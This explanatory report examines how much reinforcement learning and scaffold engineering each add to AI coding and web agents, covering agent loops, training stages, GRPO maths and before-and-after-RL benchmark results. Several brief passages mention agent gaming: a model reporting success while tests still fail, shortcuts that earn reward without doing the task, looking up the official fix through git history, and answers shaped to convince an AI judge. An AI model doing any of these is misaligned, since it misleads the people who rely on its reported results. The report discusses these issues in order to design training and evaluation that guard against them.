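# How much reinforcement learning and engineered scaffolding each contribute to AI agents

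## What are the model, its training and the scaffold in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next one. Agents fix software bugs, search the web and draft emails. Most of them combine a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, with ordinary software called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, carries out the actions it requests and ends the session.

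Developers can improve an agent by training its model further or by writing a better scaffold. The training method considered here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Changing the scaffold leaves the weights as they are. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), examines whether performance is now limited by the model, the scaffold, or the way the two fit together.

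### One agent fixes a bug

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* follows an agent through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that run the code in that file and check the results.

Before the model produces anything, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request and text that engineers wrote. That text consists of standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool.

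The model then outputs a short text request, in a fixed format, to run `npm test`. A language model only outputs text, so the scaffold has to run the command. It recognises the format, checks the command against its permission rules, runs it and adds the output to the conversation, showing that three tests failed. The request format comes from the model's training. The idea of running the tests first does too, unless the system prompt spells it out. Engineers wrote the code that reads and executes the request.

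On its second turn, the model requests the contents of two files, the faulty one and its tests. On its third, it requests an edit and then another run of the tests, and all three tests pass. Diagnosing the bug is trained behaviour, since the scaffold contains no code specific to this bug. The scaffold provides an editing tool that changes the file as the model specifies. Finally, the model outputs a sentence reporting the fix, and the scaffold stops because that output contains no tool request.

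An engineer chose that stopping rule. The loop does not check the test results itself, so the run would have ended the same way if the model had reported success while a test was still failing. Engineers can also limit turns or spending. With a limit of two tool-using turns, the run would have stopped before the edit. Anthropic sets neither limit by default.

Agents differ in which behaviour is trained into the model and which is written into the scaffold. mini-swe-agent is a deliberately small scaffold from researchers at Princeton and Stanford. Its project page, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, describes a core of about 100 lines of Python, with a command line as the only tool. Its prompt still recommends a procedure: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run the script again, try edge cases, and submit. Another agent might follow the same steps from its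 weights alone, without written instructions. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) reprint the prompt in *Lita* and object that such rules already contain part of the solution.

A formula makes the division exact. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, gives the probability of the agent's next action as

π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the task prompt, each a is an action such as a command, each y is the output that came back, and θ stands for the weights. Training changes θ. Engineers change x, the set of actions that have any effect, and how much of each y reaches the model. One complete run, from the first prompt to the final result, is a rollout.

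### The stages of training

Developers train θ in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, including a lot of computer code. That text contains few examples of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, too short to hold a long repair session.

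Several developers therefore add a newer stage, called midtraining, after pretraining. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA used sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The data consisted of whole code repositories, proposed changes with their discussion, build logs, and recorded agent sessions from more than ten scaffolds, which made up 10% of the mixture. They trained one copy of a model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the recordings, then gave both copies and the original model identical further training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the original fixed 59.7%, the copy trained without recordings 60.5% and the copy trained with them 63.5%. The team regards a difference of about one point between comparable models as run-to-run variation, so only the larger gain is meaningful. It suggests that a model can learn part of how an agent works before any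 training on rewards.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished examples, often written by a stronger model. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) used 1,000 conversations about code repositories, generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to teach a small model, Qwen3-8B, the syntax of tool requests and the basic purpose of each tool. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much larger training runs of up to three passes of 40 billion tokens each, much of it agent sessions by an open-source teacher model. The model does not learn from every token in these examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, masked instructions, user messages and tool outputs, which left 60.8% of the tokens for the model to learn from. The model thus learns to request a command but not to make up what the command returns. Singhal and colleagues found that training on tool outputs as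 well made later results worse.

RL comes last in training, more often as a series of stages than as a single one. *Rufus-Air* has seven RL stages, which start with reasoning problems, move through coding and search agents, and end with human preferences. Its developers say RL works best when the model already has stable formats and broad skills, so that rewards refine behaviour instead of teaching it from scratch. However, Singhal and colleagues cite several studies, and their own experience, in which very long fine-tuning by imitation reduced what the model later gained from RL.

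*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on another NVIDIA model, describes a software stage of RL. In each attempt, the training system opens an isolated container with the code repository, runs the agent loop of a scaffold called OpenHands, and tests the resulting code change. The reward depends on whether the change passes or fails, so a scaffold is already running during training. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use, checking and error recovery as behaviours that engineers once had to build into the scaffold but that developers increasingly train into the model.

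### The parts of a scaffold

Papers divide the scaffold differently, but their lists of parts overlap heavily. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) identifies seven subsystems from the source code of eleven agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight components. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve modules and studies five of them.

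All three include tools. A tool is a description in the prompt plus the code that carries out the action. mini-swe-agent has one tool, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43. Earendil's *What is a Harness?* (2026) explains that the scaffold usually describes the tools and lets the model decide when to use them.

Context management deals with the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Every command adds output to the conversation, so long sessions fill the window. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that no loop is viable without some way of choosing what to feed back to the model. When a session approaches the limit, Anthropic's scaffold replaces older history with a summary, which can lose instructions from early in the conversation. Memory, often a file of notes or rules, survives these cuts. Anthropic's scaffold includes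 the contents of one such file in every request.

For planning, Hu and colleagues built a to-do list that the model can rewrite at any point. The scaffold allows only one item in progress at a time, puts the current list back into the prompt and inserts a reminder when several rounds pass without an update. The main agent can also delegate part of the job to a subagent, a separate model session that starts with an empty history. Only the subagent's final report returns to the main agent, which saves space in the main agent's context window.

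Verification means checks that do not rely on the model's own report. Aider, an older coding scaffold, looks for errors after each edit and returns them to the model for up to three further attempts. Hermes, from Nous Research, blocks a final answer if the model has changed code without fresh evidence that it works. Stopping rules include caps on steps, cost or time, and detectors for an agent that is repeating itself. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, aborts after five identical tool requests. The scaffold Pi deliberately has no cap or detector.

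Few of these parts work unless the model has learned in training to use them. A to-do tool does nothing if the model never calls it, and a summary helps only if the model can continue the work from it. The size of a scaffold is also a poor guide to its contribution. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the large products serves safety, user interfaces and extensions, which no bug-fixing test measures.

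Some authors distinguish "scaffold" from "harness". Where the difference matters, Barbaste and colleagues use "scaffold" for the structural code, such as the loop, and "harness" for the finished product. Others use "scaffold" for what the software assembles before the model starts and "harness" for what manages the run. Gertler and colleagues drop this second distinction because a running agent keeps reassembling its instructions and tools. In this report, "scaffold" covers all of these. An "evaluation harness" is a separate program that runs whole agents on a set of test tasks.

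Crediting an agent's success to its "architecture" is ambiguous, because the word can refer to the neural network or to the system around it. A neural network's architecture is the design of its layers and the calculations in them. For example, the full title of the *Nemotron 3 Super* report describes a "Mixture-of-Experts Hybrid Mamba-Transformer", which combines two kinds of layer and activates only some of its components for each token. An agent's architecture is the arrangement of loop, tools and memory around the network, such as a single loop or a coordinating loop that hands work to several others. A new network design requires new training, but an engineer can replace the loop without changing the weights.

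### Where the loop and the interfaces came from

The usual source for the loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It used a large Google model, PaLM-540B, with frozen weights and up to six worked examples in the prompt. In these examples, written thoughts alternate with actions, such as a Wikipedia search, and their results. On ALFWorld, a text-based game, the prompted model beat systems that had learned by imitation or RL from thousands of game tasks by 34 percentage points. Because the two sides also used different models, this apparent win for engineering over RL cannot be credited to the loop alone. The paper also suggests that training matters. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs of the loop, a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights outperformed every prompting method on the version with 62 billion.

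In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reasoned that language models might need an interface of their own, just as programmers work better in a code editor than in a bare command line. Their interface showed a file 100 lines at a time, returned at most 50 search results, and rejected any edit in which a checker found certain errors. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 18% of 300 software issues with this interface and 11% with the plain command line. The same group later wrote mini-swe-agent because they thought newer models no longer needed most of this interface.

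### What a benchmark score belongs to

These percentages come from SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on agents. Each task consists of a code repository and a GitHub issue. The agent changes the code, and the evaluators then run tests it has not seen. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which all the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

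A model cannot take this test alone. Even the simplest early method, which asked the model once for a finished change, needed a search program to choose which files to show it. The limits on a run also affect the score. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per issue and submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out. Hu and colleagues cut the limit on one benchmark from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. A score therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold under particular limits, even when a company announces it as a property of the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of a set of mobile programming tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another. The set had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one task in the first scaffold and six in the second, and nobody had equalised the computing used in the two.

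Researchers can measure the effect of the model or the scaffold by varying one and holding the other fixed. The maintainers of SWE-bench keep a leaderboard on which every model runs in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models. Hu and colleagues made both comparisons using the wider leaderboard. The best and worst scaffolds were 19.4 percentage points apart when run with the same model, and the best and worst Claude models were 22.8 points apart when run in the same scaffold. These gaps between extremes depend on which models and scaffolds people submitted, so they show that both matter but not how much each matters in general.

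There is a further difficulty, which four of the resolve rates (in per cent) that Dai and colleagues tabulate for SWE-bench Verified illustrate:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 39.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 19.2 | 28.0 | |

The larger scaffold adds nine points to one model's score and almost nothing to the other's. Changing the model adds 19 points in one scaffold and 28 in the other. When the two effects interact like this, the score can't be split between model and scaffold in a single way, so each effect has to be reported with the scaffold or model that was held fixed.

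Isolating the effect of RL requires a stricter comparison, of the same model before and after RL, in the same scaffold and under the same limits. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4 is not enough, because they also differ in pretraining and much else. If the RL took place in the scaffold used for the test, some of the gain may come from familiarity with its tools, and only a test in a second scaffold can separate that from a more general skill.

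## How does reinforcement learning teach a language model to act?

RL repeats its cycle of attempts, scores and weight changes many times. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it gives the model no finished example to imitate, so the model can learn only from differences among its own attempts.

### One training step

In a coding run, a step starts with a batch of tasks, each a repository with a bug report and hidden tests, as in SWE-bench. The training system opens several copies of each repository, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistaken command does no damage elsewhere. It then starts the scaffold in each sandbox, and the same model works in all of them until it finishes or reaches a limit. The rollouts differ because a language model picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The model might reproduce the bug before editing anything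 in one rollout, and edit the wrong file and report success in another.

When a rollout ends, a verifier runs the hidden tests and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other rollouts of the same task. The optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights, then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts slightly more probable and those of below-average rollouts slightly less probable. The updated model attempts the next batch.

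### The policy gradient

In RL, the policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and here the policy is the model itself. The policy gradient is the formula used to update the model. Work on language models, such as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), still cites a 1992 paper by Ronald J. Williams for this formula.

∇_θ J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(oₜ | hₜ) ]

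J(θ) is the average reward that a model with weights θ earns. Its gradient, ∇_θ J(θ), is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that average fastest. E[…] is an average over tasks and rollouts. R is the reward of a rollout, and b is a baseline to compare R with. The sum runs over the tokens the model wrote, where oₜ is the token at position t, hₜ is everything in the conversation before it, and π_θ(oₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave that token. The last factor, ∇_θ log π_θ(oₜ | hₜ), is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more probable.

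The update makes all of a rollout's tokens more probable if its reward R exceeds b, and less probable if R is below b. It uses R only as a number, so any program that returns a number, such as a test suite, can serve as the verifier.

Subtracting the baseline b reduces the noise in an estimate from a limited number of rollouts without changing the average direction. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so a reward that was the same for every rollout would produce pushes that cancel out on average.

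### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to estimate the reward the model can expect from each point in its text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raised two objections: the second network is usually about as large as the model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. DeepSeek's replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs no second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same question, 64 in that paper, and uses their average reward as the baseline. The algorithm maximises

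J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min( rᵢₜ Âᵢₜ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢₜ ) − β D_KL[π_θ ‖ π_ref] } ]

where

rᵢₜ = π_θ(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_θold(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Âᵢₜ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

- G is the number of rollouts in the group, and i numbers them.
- |oᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout i, and t numbers those tokens.
- rᵢₜ is the probability of a token under the weights now in training, divided by its probability under θold, the weights that produced the rollout.
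- Âᵢₜ is the advantage: the rollout's reward Rᵢ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (std). Every token of a rollout gets the same value.
- clip(rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) is rᵢₜ itself, or the nearer limit if rᵢₜ lies outside the two limits.
- D_KL[π_θ ‖ π_ref] measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before RL, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

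Before the first update on a group, every ratio is 1 and the first term has the same gradient as the policy gradient, averaged over tokens. Clipping matters once the weights have moved. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing when its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. This keeps one group of rollouts from moving the model too far.

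Later developers kept the structure and changed details. *AgentMath* (2025) applies GRPO to rollouts with tool use. To encourage exploration, it leaves out the penalty term, and it raises the upper clipping limit so that the model learns more from improbable tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses groups of 32 in its reasoning stage, sets the clipping limits at 0.8 and 1.28, and also omits the penalty.

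### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one bug. Two succeed and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failed one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

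The same calculation for other outcomes gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Rare successes and rare failures both count heavily, partly because of the division by the standard deviation. The agent-training formula in *GLM-5* subtracts the mean without dividing, which would make the advantages in the example +0.75 and −0.25.

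### Tasks that teach nothing

In the first and last rows of the table, every reward equals the mean, so the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero. The model may have come close to a fix in one of its eight failures, but the reward does not record that, so the update contains no information about the task. The penalty term in the original GRPO still pulls the model towards the reference, but in versions without it the group does not change the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

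Discarding such groups does not recover the computing spent on them, and hard tasks produce many of them. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts fails completely 92% of the time, a group of 32 fails 72% of the time and a group of 64 fails 53% of the time. Larger groups help, but an agent's rollouts are long, so choosing tasks of suitable difficulty in the first place takes less computing.

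For mathematics and science, the *GLM-5* team kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve. The second condition screens out problems that are impossible or have a wrong answer on file. For web search, the team removed any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries. It then removed questions that an early search agent solved in a few steps, and another agent checked that each remaining question had a single, correct answer. The right difficulty changes as the model improves, so a task that was informative early in a run can end up in the bottom row of the table.

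GRPO thus learns directly only from tasks that the model can already solve sometimes, but the skills it learns there seem to carry over to tasks that the original model fails repeatedly. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares small models before and after RL by giving each K attempts per task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only made the original model's successes more frequent, the original should catch up as K grows. The trained models stayed ahead with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, though the tests cover a limited number of attempts.

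### Text the model did not write

Much of an agent's rollout is text from tools, such as file contents and test results. The algorithm leaves these tokens out of the update, as in supervised fine-tuning. In RL, this follows from the probability of a rollout, which is the product of the model's probability for each token it wrote and the environment's probability for each output it returned. The weights affect only the model's probabilities, so the environment's drop out of the gradient. Tool output still matters because it is part of hₜ, the text on which the model bases its next token.

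The training system therefore has to know exactly which tokens the model wrote. According to *GLM-5*, if the scaffold passes on ordinary text and the training program converts it back into tokens, the new tokens may split a word or treat a space differently from the originals, so advantages end up attached to the wrong tokens. Zhipu's engineers put a gateway between the scaffold and the model that records the original tokens.

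### One reward for hundreds of actions

An agent's rollout can contain hundreds of separate actions, unlike a mathematical answer, which is one continuous text. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. Long repair sessions take many more steps. The agent receives a single reward at the end, and RL researchers call the problem of dividing it among the actions credit assignment. In *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, a survey of bug-fixing agents, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that most RL methods in the field use only the final pass or fail, so it is unclear which steps deserve the credit.

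Basic GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same credit. In the example with eight rollouts, a pointless file search in a successful rollout gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. The method works because the errors tend to cancel across rollouts. If the model opened the README in all eight, the pushes on that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. If it ran a script to reproduce the bug in both successes and two of the failures, the pushes on that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3. This is a rough picture, since the same action occurs at different points in different conversations, and a single group can easily reward an action that appeared in the successes by chance. The more actions a rollout contains, the more rollouts it takes to separate the useful ones from the rest.

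The factor 1/|oᵢ| gives every rollout the same total weight, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* divides by the number of tokens in the whole group instead, which gives long rollouts more influence.

Some methods assign credit more finely. PPO's second network estimates progress during the rollout, GiGPO derives denser signals from the same final rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* also tried a separate reward for each reasoning step. Different kinds of reward have their own risks. Another solution is a teacher. At the end of GLM-5's training, its developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers, each on the kind of task it had trained for, and replaced the advantage with

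Âᵢₜ = log( π_teacher(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_θ(oᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) )

A token gets a positive advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the model does, and a negative advantage if the teacher assigns it a lower one. Because each token now has its own advantage, a group needs only one rollout. *GLM-5* used this step to recover skills that the model had lost over successive RL stages. This step passes on only what the teachers have already learned, partly from group rewards.

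Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the model's technical report, the company used RL to train nine models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It controlled effort by giving each problem a token budget and a reward of −1 for exceeding it. It started with the largest budget, then reduced it to produce the lower-effort models. A single final model then generated its own rollouts and learned, token by token, from whichever of the nine matched the domain and effort level.

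### Training on slightly outdated weights

The step described at the start of this section is synchronous, meaning the optimiser waits until all rollouts have finished. The wait is brief for short answers, but agent rollouts can take minutes or hours. A few take much longer than the rest, so expensive processors sit idle until the slowest rollout ends.

GLM-5's agent training uses separate processors to run the model and to train it. The processors running the model produce rollouts continuously and can run more than 1,000 at once. The training processors update the weights whenever enough rollouts have accumulated, and send the new weights back after a set number of updates. A long rollout may therefore begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one, and the model has changed again by the time the rollout reaches the optimiser.

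The ratio rᵢₜ corrects for such a gap, but computing it requires knowing how probable each token was when the model wrote it. Keeping every old version of the model to recompute these probabilities would be impractical, so *GLM-5* stores them during the rollout. It also removes a token from the update if its ratio falls outside set limits. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, for example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 has a ratio of 1.4 and is removed. If the oldest model version that contributed to a rollout is too many updates behind the current one, the system discards the whole rollout. *GLM-5* accepts some remaining bias in return for speed and stability.

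Kimi K3's training instead pauses unfinished rollouts. Once a chosen fraction of the rollouts has finished, generation stops, the optimiser updates the weights, and the remaining rollouts resume in the next round. Resumed rollouts mix tokens from different versions of the model, and a penalty on each token limits the effect. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, describes contexts of up to a million tokens in this stage, with rollouts and sandboxes that persist between rounds. To pause a rollout, the system has to save the sandbox's files and running programs. The commentary on the report gives 133 milliseconds for saving a sandbox and 49 for resuming it. Pausing sandboxes also saves resources within a rollout, because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next output.

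### Testing and recovering from errors

RL can teach a model to test its work without a specific reward for testing. If rollouts in which the model runs the tests before finishing pass more often than the others, RL makes running the tests more probable, as with the reproduction script. The model can learn to recover from errors in the same way. When a command fails early in two rollouts and the model corrects it in only one, that rollout is more likely to pass, so RL reinforces the correction.

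*GLM-5* credits its RL algorithms with better planning and self-correction, and *Kimi K3* links RL across domains to reliable work on long tasks. Both claims concern complete training programmes, so RL is not the only possible cause. GLM-5, for example, was also trained on examples of error correction during supervised fine-tuning. Its developers left mistaken steps in the example sessions but excluded them from the training loss, so that the model would learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

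RL also doesn't always teach a model to check its own work enough. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained with asynchronous RL on conversation, coding and office tasks, concludes that agent training needs stronger verification and self-checking to address the model's remaining weaknesses. A reward given at the end of a task encourages testing only when testing changes that reward. If the model's first edits nearly always pass, or if the hidden tests miss the errors that a careful check would find, rollouts with and without a check earn the same reward.

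### What engineers build before the model can learn

Training agents with RL takes a good deal of engineering. Li and colleagues name three components: the algorithm, the reward and the scaffold that runs the rollouts. Training also needs a source of tasks.

Zhipu's engineers built more than 10,000 software environments from real bug reports and their accepted fixes, across thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. An automated pipeline worked out how to install each project and run its tests. Language models then wrote code that reads the test output and identifies which tests fail before the fix and pass after it, and which should pass both times. The first group checks whether the agent fixed the bug, and the second checks whether it broke anything else. For command-line tasks, one agent built each environment and another revised it, partly to close off shortcuts that would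 earn the reward without completing the task.

The training system also has to distinguish the agent's failures from failures of the system itself. If a sandbox crashes, no tests pass, and a reward of 0 would penalize actions that didn't cause the crash. The system in *GLM-5* logs the cause of each failure and excludes rollouts whose sandbox crashed. If more than half of a group's rollouts are valid (at least five in a group of eight), the system repeats some of them to replace the excluded ones. Otherwise, it drops the group.

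At Moonshot AI, aggressive agents crashed the operating system that ordinary containers share, so the company switched to small virtual machines, each with its own operating system. It created about 51 million of them to train and evaluate Kimi K3. Some held copies of finished work that the verifier could examine without altering the original. *NitroBox*, a paper on faster sandboxes, attributes an important share of rollout time to creating, running and resetting containers.

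The scaffold runs in each of these rollouts and determines which actions the model can try. Li and colleagues found that developers of bug-fixing models most often use OpenHands as the scaffold. Moonshot AI built a scaffold from interchangeable modules for tools, prompts, context management, memory and subagents. It can reproduce existing products such as Claude Code and Codex, and Moonshot AI used different combinations of modules for different groups of training tasks.

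## How much does reinforcement learning add when the scaffold stays the same?

Three open projects from 2026 published scores for the same model in the same scaffold before and after RL. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to repair software and to use websites. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained repair agents of two sizes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train an NVIDIA model to repair code in a single answer, then tested it in two scaffolds.

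| Project | Model | Scaffold | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3, 30B | mini-swe-agent | 64.3 | 67.5 | 3.2 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 35B | mini-swe-agent | 61.4 | 69.1 | 7.7 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 4B | browser loop | 52.0 | 68.4 | 16.4 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | R2E-Gym | 57.8 | 61.4 | 3.6 |
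| Song and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | R2E-Gym | 27.6 | 33.4 | 5.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Nemotron, 30B | Agentless Mini | 41.9 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Nemotron, 30B | OpenHands | 49.8 | 50.8 | 1.0 |

The browser row averages three benchmarks of tasks on live websites. The other rows are resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified. "30B" means 30 billion weights.

### What imitation had already added

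Before Peng and colleagues trained it, the 30B Qwen3 model fixed 22.0% of 500 issues when run in OpenHands. After supervised fine-tuning on about 107,000 rollouts from two stronger models, it fixed 62.1% in OpenHands and 64.3% in mini-swe-agent. RL in mini-swe-agent then raised its score there to 67.5%. The paper reports a total rise of 45.5 points, but that compares a starting score in OpenHands with a final score in mini-swe-agent. With the scaffold held fixed, supervised fine-tuning added 40.1 points in OpenHands, and RL added 3.2 points, or 16 issues, in mini-swe-agent.

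Poor task selection is unlikely to explain the small gain. The team ran the fine-tuned model eight times on each candidate task and kept about 2,000 tasks that the model solved one to four times. During training, it generated 16 rollouts per task and picked eight, aiming for three to five successes among them, so that the rewards within a group would rarely all be the same.

Song and colleagues found a similar split. Their 32B model started at 6.2% in OpenHands and reached 57.8% in the R2E-Gym scaffold after imitating about 60,000 rollouts. RL then added 3.6 points. Gains from imitating more rollouts had begun to flatten at about 48,000, so RL helped when more rollouts of the same kind were adding little. The 4B model gained more from RL, but it comes from a different generation of Qwen models, so the comparison does not show that smaller models benefit more.

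The browser agent is the exception. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 412 example sessions because they had found that too much imitation leaves a model in a narrow pattern that RL struggles to change. Imitation raised its average success rate from 38.1% to 52.0%, and RL on about 2,200 tasks raised it to 68.4%. The 4B model ended above the 61.2% average of the 235B model that had produced its examples. Imitation was still a useful starting point. On the team's evaluation tasks, RL applied directly to the original model stayed below 40%, while RL after imitation passed 50%. A language model judged success in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from answers that are better at convincing a judge.

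The same team also varied the amount of imitation directly. It applied RL to one model that had imitated 512 rollouts and to another that had imitated the full set:

| Examples before RL | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 48.1% → 50.1% | 22.0% → 28.7% |
| about 107,000 | 64.3% → 67.5% | 51.0% → slightly lower |

SWE-bench Multilingual contains issues in other programming languages, which the training tasks hardly covered. After light imitation, RL helped most on these unfamiliar tasks, but after heavy imitation it helped only on familiar ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that heavy imitation narrows the range of behaviour that RL can select from. The model trained with heavy imitation was still far better on both benchmarks, so the result doesn't justify skipping imitation.

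The Qwen3.5 model gained 7.7 points from RL, but the team started with a released model that was already a capable agent. Yang and colleagues list that model, without the extra RL, at 69.2% in OpenHands, almost exactly what it scored in mini-swe-agent after RL. The two scores come from different laboratories, but RL may have mainly taught the model to do in a small scaffold what it could already do in a larger one.

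### Repair without an agent

Yang and colleagues asked whether a model must practise as an agent at all. In "agentless" repair, ordinary software finds the relevant files, and the model writes a fix in a single answer without using tools. Training on this kind of repair takes less compute because no sandbox has to run. Since most of the tasks had no working environment, the team used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade the fixes instead of executing them.

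After 40 to 50 training steps, the model's average over four attempts per issue rose by 2.4 points in an agentless scaffold and by 1.0 point in OpenHands, where it works as a full agent. The team concludes that better code repair carries over between scaffolds. The evidence for that is weak because Singhal and colleagues attribute differences of about one point to run-to-run variation, although averaging four attempts makes the scores steadier than a single run. The released model was also trained with RL inside OpenHands, with real tests as the reward. It scored 50.2% in OpenHands, 0.4 points above its score before the agentless stage.

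### Longer attempts and more attempts

Models with the same limits can still use different amounts of compute. In Song and colleagues' tests, the 32B model took about 94 turns per issue before RL and 111 after it, where a turn is one model output and the scaffold's response. After RL, it ran more commands, made more edits, and often worked until turn 120 or later out of the 150 allowed. The extra turns do not account for the whole gain, since the model beat its earlier version at every turn limit tested. But RL did partly teach the model to use more inference compute on each issue.

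The gain from RL also depended on a minor scaffold setting. The team's scaffold blocks `git log` and `git show` because an agent can use them to look up the official fix. With the commands allowed, the model scored 57.0% before RL and 58.4% after, so the gain fell from 3.6 points to 1.4. The team's explanation is that the model had never practised with these commands and used them badly.

Developers can also run an agent several times and submit the best attempt. Peng and colleagues trained a 4B model to predict whether a rollout had succeeded, using rollouts left over from 20 earlier RL experiments. When this model chose among six attempts by the RL-trained Qwen3.5 agent, the resolve rate rose from 69.7% to 73.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 82.4%. The agent was the best of three RL variants trained with different rewards, which scored between 69.1% and 69.7%. Choosing among six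 attempts therefore improved the resolve rate more than changing the reward did, but it required running the agent six times on every issue.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, selection nearly erased the effect of RL:

| 32B model | One attempt | Best of eight, as chosen by a model | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.8% | 70.2% | 12.4 points |
| After RL | 61.4% | 70.8% | 9.4 points |

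The selector predicts the test report that each fix would produce. Its input includes test cases, so these scores may overstate what selection can achieve on a new bug that has no tests yet. Still, in eight attempts the model before RL evidently produced a correct fix for many issues that it failed on a single try, and a good selector could find that fix. RL made a correct fix more likely on the first attempt. It requires extra compute only once, during training, while making eight attempts takes eight times as much compute on every issue.

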